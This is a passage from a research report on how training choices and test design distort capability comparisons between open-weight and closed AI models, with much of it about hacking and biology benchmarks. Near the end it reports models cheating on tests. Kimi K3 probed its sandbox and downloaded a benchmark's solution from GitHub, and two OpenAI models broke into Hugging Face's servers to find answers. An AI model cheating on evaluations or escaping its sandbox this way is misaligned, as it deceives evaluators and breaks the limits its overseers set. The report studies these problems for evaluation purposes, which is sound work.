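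The filter also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. A search tool could supply the same material, although a person could also use the tool without the model. Adding the rival defence to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

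It isn't clear how far the result extends to commercial models. The models tested were small and lightly trained, and couldn't hold a conversation. A larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe filtering's record so far as mixed. They cite OpenAI's gpt-oss, where filtering proved ineffective, and complain that developers often don't disclose how much text they removed. Hacking is even harder to filter because it is so closely tied to ordinary programming. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that limiting such capabilities can conflict with a developer's commercial aims.

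Filtering hazardous text out of training data probably makes the effect of release date look too small. Several developers began to mention such filtering publicly in 2025, so a newer model may score lower on WMDP than an older one of the same general ability. Filtering should also reduce the effect of size within a family trained on the same filtered text, because the larger models have fewer hazardous facts to learn. When models from different developers are compared, the direction of the bias in the size effect depends on whether the larger or the smaller model was trained on filtered data.

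### Practice for the test

A developer can also raise a score by making training resemble the test, for example by mixing question-and-answer text into pretraining or choosing the blend of data that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they don't consider it cheating. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Training on the top-ranked documents raises scores.

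Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score on average at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

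The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which left the newer models with a lead too small to distinguish from zero.

Two other experiments suggest that practice is the cause. When the team fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models gained a lead over the other older models similar to the newer models' lead. On two other tests, newer models had no lead when the options were hidden, but gained one when the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice. If newer models had just memorised the questions, hiding the options should have made less difference.

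The finding compares models trained with equal compute, but someone choosing a model to run at home cares more about parameter count. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train, and the smaller model needs much less memory. Practice for the tests therefore can't fully explain Puri's estimate that the model size needed for a given score falls tenfold each year. That estimate may still be too high, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem on five tests from a later Hugging Face leaderboard, apparently the one Puri used.

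Differences in how much models have practiced the test format also distort the measured effect of size. Without practice, models scored near chance on MMLU until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20, a seventeenth as much. A small model that has never seen the format can appear to have no relevant knowledge, which makes the effect of size look too large and can suggest a threshold where there is none.

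#### The 2026 follow-up

A weakness of the method is that its results can depend on the choice of practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid using a practice set. They train the model on a single solved example to teach it the format. The model then attempts the test questions many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The model never sees the correct answers to those questions.

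They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Qwen and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same preparation, the lead almost vanished. When Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of one test, the models did nearly as well on the other half, which suggests that training on test questions caused little overfitting.

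WMDP scores may be less sensitive to practice, at least among models that have already seen many multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 more, and each gained only about two points. The gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model's low score reflects missing knowledge.

A model's score after fine-tuning is often the better measure of its potential for misuse, because an attacker can fine-tune an old open-weight model too. A tester who doesn't fine-tune the model may underrate it.

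#### Does this carry over to agent tasks?

Practice clearly raises scores on agent tasks, but there the gains look more like real skill. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. Hidden tests graded each attempt. The reward was the share of requirements the model met, and it dropped to zero if the model broke something that had worked before. These are the results on the six benchmarks:

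| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The team had collected its training tasks before four of these benchmarks came out, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains on those four. The model also improved with two sets of tools it had not used in training. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects can take hours, it went from one success to five.

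On DeepSWE, the original model's median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned to finish the job by checking every requirement and testing its own work. That habit could matter a great deal in hacking, because an exploit that almost works is no use to an attacker. However, the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark only once with the trained model.

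Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, found much less transfer. They took models that other teams had fine-tuned on records of agents fixing bugs for SWE-bench, and tested them on writing, completing and repairing code in Django, a web framework. Django supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-benchVerified, so a general gain in skill should have shown up in these tests, but it mostly didn't.

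The two results may be compatible. All of Mehta and colleagues' benchmarks involve long tasks with tools, whereas Shibaev and colleagues asked for a single answer without tools. Shibaev and colleagues' models were also far smaller, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Training on agent tasks may improve performance on other agent tasks but do little for code written in a single attempt.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment for hacking by giving older and newer models the same practice and then comparing them. The gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came entirely from post-training, which shows how much difference further training might make. If newer models hack better because they have had more practice, comparisons by release date wrongly attribute to newness a skill that an attacker could add to an older model, although writing good training tasks takes experts.

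### Leaked test questions

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. The model may then reproduce memorized answers.

The usual check searches the training data for text that matches a question, such as a run of 13 identical words or 50 identical characters, but it misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and had a language model judge whether solving one would amount to solving the other.

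They found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the contest site Codeforces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches. They also found exact copies of about half of a logic test in data that Olmo's developers had used for reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected this mistake.

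To measure the effect, the team mixed reworded questions from half of a reasoning test into the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They included four copies of each question per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Scores on the other half of the test, which the models hadn't seen in any form, were 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. Most results on a related test barely changed. A leak can therefore raise scores even on questions that didn't leak, without a broader gain in ability.

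Some teams now run a stricter check that looks for similar meaning as well as matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Outsiders can't do this for most models because few developers publish their training data, but they can look for signs of memorization. In *From Small to Large*, models were given only the answer options from medical exam questions and had to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, but their accuracy held up on the rest. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of their scores, although a model can fail to reproduce a question it was trained on.

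Models may have trained on WMDP's questions and answers, which have been public since March 2024. Its biology questions also draw on published papers, which any large scientific training set may include. A model that learned a fact from one of those papers has the knowledge the test is meant to measure, but a model that learned it from a reworded copy of the question may know little else about the subject. A word-matching filter would probably miss such a copy. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't search for WMDP questions, so their results show that the risk is realistic but not how large it is for this test.

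Contamination exaggerates the effect of date, because only models trained after a test's publication can have its questions in their training data. It can exaggerate the effect of size too. *Train Once, Answer All* found that planting test questions in the training data raised larger models' scores more than smaller models'. The Llama results on WMDP probably avoid most of this distortion, because Meta gives Llama 3.3's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, three months before the test came out. Later fine-tuning could still have included some of the questions.

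### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is common in open research. For example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) presents a training recipe with about 430,000 task records, most generated by GLM-5.2. The tasks include software engineering and command-line work.

Fine-tuning can do more than make a model familiar with a test. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, most of the models that had a lead lost it once every model had the same preparation, but one that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1 kept its lead. That evidence comes from mathematics, but distillation might also improve hacking, which likewise involves long reasoning that a student model can imitate. It may do less for hazardous biology if the stronger model refuses to answer such questions.

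US officials have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

The accusation doesn't show how much of these developers' progress comes from distillation. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs.

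Distillation makes the effect of size look too small when the smaller models are the distilled ones, as with Llama's 1B and 3B. It makes the effect of date look larger, because later models can learn from teachers that didn't exist when earlier ones came out. It also shortens the measured lag between open-weight and closed models. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, that lag could lengthen once American companies restrict access to their models' outputs. Those restrictions couldn't prevent distillation from GLM-5.2, because its weights are already public.

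### Fine-tuned copies with new dates

Many "new" open-weight models are fine-tuned copies of older ones. Casper and colleagues describe models that pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, and report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Such a copy has a new upload date but usually the same parameter count as the original. For example, Mehta and colleagues' model is dated October 2026, but it is the same size as Kimi K2.7 Code, and its only new part is a small set of added weights.

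If most copies score about the same as the original, they hide progress. Suppose a model released in January scores 60% and a new model of the same size released in December scores 80%. If December also brings four fine-tuned copies of the January model, each still at 60%, the average December score is

(80 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 64%

Release date then appears to add 4 points, although the new generation added 20. Plotting the best score so far would avoid this error, but it would attribute to release date any gain from further training on an old base model. The bias is in the opposite direction for refusals, because a copy without safeguards counts as a new model with a very high compliance rate. Newer models as a group can therefore look less safe even if every developer's own releases have improved.

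## How does the design of a test change the ranking?

Changing the rules of a test can change which model ranks first, even if the models and tasks stay the same. The biggest effects come from limits on how long a model may work and from how testers count refusals. Either effect can be larger than the gap between open-weight and closed models.

### A message limit that changed the leader

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, 19 of them open-weight, on 50 defensive security tasks. In each task, the model reads about an attack, searches a system's logs for traces of it, and writes a rule that would detect it next time. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages. A model that hits this limit scores zero on the task, even if it had already passed some stages.

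At 70 messages, Kimi K3 had the highest score, 0.69 out of 1. When the team raised the limit to 300, GLM-5.3 Flash took the lead with 0.74, and Kimi K3 scored 0.72. DeepSeek's V4 Flash rose from 0.51 to 0.62. At the lower limit it had run out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, so its average on the 38 that it finished was

0.51 × 50 / 38 ≈ 0.67

The model's score at the higher limit is below 0.67, probably because the tasks that take longest are also harder. The lower limit understated the model's ability, but leaving out the unfinished tasks would have overstated it.

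The new order of the top models is uncertain. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.74 in a run with a 150-message limit, with two unfinished tasks repeated at 300. A run with a 300-message limit for every task scored 0.70, which would put the model third, and Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as tied. The evidence is stronger that the 70-message limit penalised some models and not others. Google's Gemma 4 31B never reached that limit, so raising it couldn't have helped.

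Gemma's score depended on another setting, reasoning before answering, which its developer turns off by default. The model scored 0.39 with reasoning off and 0.52 with it on, enough to move it about four places in the final ranking.

### How many tokens to allow

The jump in GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which The Decoder reports from the Lyptus study, came from raising the limit from 2 million tokens per task to 10 million. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, the larger budget was worth

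log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress, more than the open-weight GLM-5's whole lag. If GLM-5 gained as much from extra tokens, its horizon would rise from about 1.5 hours to 5, and a tester who gave only GLM-5 the larger budget would find it ahead of the best closed models.

Some of the gain may come from retrying failed tasks. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, Lyptus repeated only the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. If so, the model kept all its earlier successes, including lucky ones, and its score could not fall.

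*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AISI, explains why the institute still limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time even with the limit. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what the newest ones can do.

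On cyber ranges, where attacks are longer, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Newer models still did better when the budget was fixed. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step network attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

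McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how token budgets affect the scores of up to 12 closed models on seven benchmarks. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A failed hacking attempt under a modest token limit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Bigger budgets helped much less in software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points.

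Newer models gained more from large budgets in this study, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. A small budget therefore probably understates the effect of release date. It can also hide the gap between open-weight and closed models. With a small budget, GLM-5.2 could have ranked first in UK AISI's test on the network range. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at step 11.

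### Do small models gain more from a larger budget?

The answer depends on whether the tester gives every model the same number of tokens or the same amount of computing. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the approximation that a model with N parameters needs 2N operations per token. If attempts are equally long, the number of attempts k that a model gets from a computing budget C is

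k = C / (2N)

A 7-billion-parameter model therefore gets ten attempts for every one that a 70-billion-parameter model gets. If each of the small model's attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose the small model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average on a single attempt is still 10%, but after ten attempts it has solved only

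0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 45%

of the tasks, and no number of attempts could take it above 50%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning problems. Extra computation can lift a small model above a larger one, but whether it does depends on the task and on how the model uses the computation.

Stronger models seem to gain more from the same number of tokens on long attacks. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of five models tested on the 32-step range, stopped improving well before the token limit, apparently because it couldn't complete the next steps. Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' sizes, so this is evidence about capability and release date, not size.

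Garg and colleagues found a different pattern on their shorter defensive tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost far less to run than their developers' flagship models, gained most from the higher message limit. The old limit had been cutting them off before they finished.

None of these studies varies the budget across several sizes of one model family on hacking tasks, so the effect of size remains uncertain. But at equal cost, cheaper models have an advantage if they can solve a task at least occasionally.

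### Tools and instructions

A model does hacking tasks through a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes back their results and sometimes splits the work into steps. *Beyond Fable* (Nohl) describes how the security firm SRLabs tested whether a small model with a good harness could match much larger ones. The firm ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, which ran in the cloud.

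The models reviewed the source code of a finance dashboard with about 150 source files and a voting application with about 85, looking for security flaws. The table gives the number of flaws each model reported.

| Model | Finance app, single prompt | Finance app, work split into steps | Voting app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | 54 (49 without duplicates) | 19 |
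| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not tested | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 17 | not tested |

Nohl concludes that prompt design matters more than model size. Qwen's results support this, since it reported as many distinct flaws as GLM-5 on the finance app despite having only about 3 billion active parameters. But a better harness can also widen the gap between large and small models. Splitting the work helped the large models more than it helped Gemma. Claude's count rose by 95% and Gemma's by 42%, so Claude's lead grew from 10 findings to 26.

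The ranking also depended on the application. GLM-5 tied for first on the finance app but came last of three on the voting app, where Qwen led.

These are raw counts, so false alarms raise a model's score. SRLabs had experts and a development team check the quality of the findings, but the counts include unconfirmed flaws. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* reports that nearly a third of the flaws Kimi K3 flagged were false alarms (a precision of 0.684). SRLabs also had a closed Claude model write the instructions for the two local models, so the results don't show what those models could do alone.

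A comparison by the security company Graphistry has a similar problem. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 capture-the-flag tasks, and Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness, Louie.ai. The gap of 12 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error of about 18 points. Even if Claude's lead is real, the result doesn't show how much of it came from the harness.

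Small changes in prompt wording can also affect scores. When CAISI ran mathematics tests without a prompt format that Z.ai had supplied, scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who uses one developer's recommended settings but not another's can create a gap of that size between the scores of equally good models.

### What to do with refusals

A tester can count a refusal as a failure, leave out the task, ask again or switch off the safeguard. If refusals count as failures and are equally likely on every task, then

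measured score = ability × (1 − refusal rate)

A closed model that could solve 60% of the tasks but refuses half of them scores 30%, so it would rank below an open-weight model that can solve only 40% but never refuses.

OpenAI's results show how much refusals might lower a score. Andrey (2026), who writes the newsletter *Last Week in AI*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.5% on OpenAI's internal test of advanced hacking. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer refusals that OpenAI offers to vetted users, scored 95%. GPT-5.6-Cyber may also have had more security training. But Sol clearly has considerable hacking skill, since it was one of two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July.

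The Next Web reported that refusals also stopped SaferAI from finishing its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI avoided much of this problem by testing closed models with their external filters switched off, although it left the refusals trained into the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of UK AISI's short tasks, mostly ones that involved working out what a program does without its source code, but it complied after UK AISI asked again a few times.

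Leaving out refused questions can also change a ranking, and may have done so in SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would have scored about 47% and 48%, below GPT-5.5's 53% rather than above it.

Whether to test a closed model with its filters on depends on the purpose of the comparison. To estimate when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, a tester should switch off the closed model's filters, which usually widens the measured gap between the two. A tester comparing the help that an ordinary customer can get today should leave the filters on, which can narrow or reverse the gap. For misuse, it makes little sense to count an open-weight model's refusals as a lack of ability, because a user can remove them.

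### How to count a success

Allowing repeated attempts makes an unreliable model look closer to a reliable one. In the UK AISI / CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model completed it in seven of ten. If those are the true success rates, the gap is 60 percentage points on a single attempt. With ten attempts each, Kimi K3 would succeed at least once 65% of the time and the closed model almost always, so the gap would shrink to 35 points.

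Feedback between attempts also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. Repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but less so in biology, where an experiment may take weeks to reveal a mistake.

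The definition of success can favour one group of models. One stage of Garg and colleagues' benchmark originally gave credit if at least two of a model's searches returned any data. The median open-weight model scored 0.92 on this measure and the median closed model 0.80. When the team instead measured whether the model had tested the search it finally submitted, the closed models led by 0.96 to 0.84. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which ran only about four searches per task but always tested the one it submitted, rose from 0.52 to 1.00.

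Answer format can change the size of a gap without changing the ranking. In both the medical exam study and the experiment with filtered training data described earlier, the gap was about one and a half times as large when the questions had no multiple-choice options.

### One model on three hacking suites

GLM-5.2 can look level with closed models or well behind them, depending on the type of task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from three of the firm's suites:

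| Suite | Type of task | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Tasks | Single technical problems | Strongest results, with technical depth comparable to closed models |
| CyScenarioBench | Attacks with several dependent stages | No tasks solved |
| FrontierCyber | Open-ended search for flaws in real targets | No tasks solved |

According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, Atomic Tasks covers network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection. GLM-5.2 did well on many of the technical skills involved, such as reverse engineering and building custom exploits. On CyScenarioBench it often got through the early stages but couldn't complete an attack, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better from start to finish. A tester who used only Atomic Tasks might have found little or no gap between GLM-5.2 and those closed models.

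The ranking depends heavily on whether a test gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 sometimes ran its own code on the target or got into an internal network on tasks that it failed, but a count of completed tasks scores these attempts as zero. ExploitBench instead gives credit for 16 separate capabilities, which explains Kimi K3's score of 32% on that test.

CyScenarioBench was at first too hard to reveal any gap between closed and open-weight models. Irregular notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to do so in the firm's tests. The suite would have shown no gap in 2025, then a gap, then a smaller one, even if the underlying difference had stayed constant. Irregular doesn't say how many tasks or attempts each suite included, so the size of the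 differences is unclear.

### Which tasks and which models

CAISI's results for three models show how far a lead can shrink when a test is too easy:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| CTF-Archive (hard hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
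| PortBench (translating software between languages) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first on the mathematics test, but it leads Mythos Preview by less than two questions out of 58. On PortBench, it scores only about half as much as Mythos Preview. Capture-the-flag tests, which are made up of hacking puzzles, may also soon stop separating the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds signs that these tests are approaching saturation.

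UK AISI keeps to a fixed set of 70 tasks because old tasks are still useful for comparisons over time. A fixed set can become too easy for new models, but this is less of a concern here because the institute's matches also held on its full set of tasks.

Testing only the likely leaders, as the institute did, is a sensible way to estimate a lag, although the estimate will be too long if the institute missed a better model. But a sample of leaders leaves out small models and disappointing new releases, so it can't show how a typical model's score changes with size or release date.

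The mix of tests can also differ between models on the same chart. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it. They based its overall hacking score on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the other models' scores also included other kinds of task. Kimi K3's place on the chart is therefore less certain and depends heavily on its skill at one kind of exploit.

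### Numerical precision, hosting and model version

Two people who test the same open-weight model may run different versions of it. Some versions are compressed, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter instead of the original 16 because Z.ai seems to use the 8-bit version for its customers. To check this and its other settings, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two general tests.

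The hosting provider can also affect scores, because it might use different settings or add filters. Such differences can reverse a size comparison, as in the independent evaluation that scored gpt-oss-120b below gpt-oss-20b. CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench also varied, from 21.4% in its July report to 24% in its joint assessment with UK AISI later that month. That 2.6-point difference is about a third of Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2.

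Closed models can change without a new name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, and the later one did so in six. On a chart that gives both the same name and release date, the difference would look like chance.

### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access may look up the answer. In August 2026, the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had done this in a hacking test. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the test environment blocked most websites but allowed a few that supply software packages, including GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the solution.

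Frontier Security had built the environment with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and blamed a leak in the sandbox. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI rejected that account and said users are responsible for configuring the software. Both statements are consistent with a badly configured network. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 didn't try to hack anything once it was online, but it had no need to because the answers were freely available.

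Two OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, one of the tests on which Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's gains, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Breaking into a real company takes more skill than most benchmark tasks, but a score obtained from stolen answers would not measure a model's ability to do the tasks.

The way a test scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. Andrey reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

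A model's score can also depend on the order of testing if testers don't reset the target between runs. RAND saw one model use the progress that a different model had made on the same target.

### What a usable comparison should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets and comparing model generations at matched budgets. For a comparison by size or release date, readers also need to know:

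- the exact version of each model, its total and active parameters, and the date its weights came out
- the numerical precision, the hosting provider and the reasoning setting
- the limits on tokens, messages and time, and how many attempts reached them
- the tools and prompts, and whether the tester adapted them to each model
- which safeguards were on, how often each model refused, and how refusals affected the score
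- the number of tasks and attempts, the margin of error, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- which tasks and models the tester left out, and why
- what the model could reach online, and how the tester checked for copied answers

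## How can the effects of size and date be separated?

The largest open-weight models are also among the newest. Meta's biggest Llama had 405 billion parameters in 2024, Kimi K2 had 1 trillion in 2025 and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in 2026. In a plot of score against size, some of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from newer training methods, and in a plot of score against date, some of the apparent effect of date comes from size. This confounding remains even if every test is run perfectly. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs models that break the pattern, especially small new ones.

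### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every model's score follows one rule exactly:

score = 40 + 12 × log₁₀(parameters / 8 billion) + 10 × (years since 2024)

The true effects are then 12 points per tenfold increase in size and 10 points per year. An analyst who doesn't know the rule has three models:

| Model | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2024 | 40 |
| 80B | 2025 | 62 |
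| 800B | 2026 | 84 |

The scores rise by 22 points per tenfold increase in size when plotted against size, and by 22 points per year when plotted against date. Both lines fit perfectly, and so does any other pair of effects that adds up to 22, such as 30 for size and −8 for date. Even a thousand more models wouldn't separate the two effects if size still grew tenfold each year.

Adding an 8B model from 2026, which scores 60, separates the two effects. The two 8B models differ only in date, by two years, so the effect of date is (60 − 40) / 2 = 10 points per year. The two 2026 models differ only in size, by two tenfold increases, so the effect of size is (84 − 60) / 2 = 12 points per tenfold increase.

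The extra model helps separate the effects only if the analysis includes both size and date. Fitting a straight line to all four scores using size alone still gives an increase of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in size, and using date alone gives about 15.5 points per year.

In real data the overlap is only partial, but it still makes the estimates less certain. If r is the correlation between date and the logarithm of size, the margin of error on each effect is wider by a factor of

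1 / √(1 − r²)

than it would be with no correlation. The factor is only 1.15 when r is 0.5, but 2.3 when r is 0.9 and about 7 when r is 0.99.

### The regression

With many models, the standard tool is a regression that estimates both effects at once:

g(score) = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × date + developer term + error

Here b is the effect of a tenfold increase in size at a fixed date, c is the effect of a release date one year later at a fixed size, and g is a transformation of the score. The developer term is a separate constant for each developer. It accounts for consistent differences between developers, such as how well they clean their data, so b and c depend mostly on comparisons between models from the same developer.

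Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a regression of this kind to 809 open-weight and closed models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and size by training compute. They divided the releases into three periods of nine to twelve months.

Tenfold more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At equal compute, models from the last period also did better than those from the first. To match them, a model from the first period would have needed

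10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute, where 0.692 is the estimated effect of the last period and 0.789 the effect of tenfold compute. But the middle period's effect was 0.702, so the whole gain came early and none came between the second period and the third. A single figure per year would have hidden that. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the effect of the last period fell to 0.307, too small to distinguish from zero.

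Compute, period and developer together explained 53% of the variation in scores. Much of the remaining variation was between models from the same developer. At the major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute than one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

#### Parameters or compute?

The meaning of the date effect depends on whether the regression measures size by parameters or by training compute. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as the older Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which a regression on parameters treats as a large effect of date. The two models took similar compute to train, so date has almost no effect in a regression on compute.

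Predicting what will run on a laptop next year requires the first regression, while a regulator setting a compute threshold needs the second.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

The regression assumes that each tenfold step adds the same amount everywhere, which can't be true of raw percentages. A model that scores 95% has no room to gain another 12 points. The usual remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

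g(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. On a multiple-choice test, the analyst should first correct the score for guessing, as Mertens and colleagues did.

The logit of exactly 0% or 100% is infinite, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats any score below 0.5% as 0.5% and any above 99.5% as 99.5%. This keeps the logits finite, but if two models both fail every task on a cyber range, no transformation of their scores will show which was closer to succeeding.

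An item-response model can combine tests of different difficulty into one estimate of each model's capability, as CAISI did for hacking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and also estimates how steeply each benchmark's scores rise with capability. An old model and a new one with no test in common can still be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. The analyst can then use estimated capability in the regression instead of a single test score.

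A general index combines every skill into one number, so it could miss a model with unusual hacking skill. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

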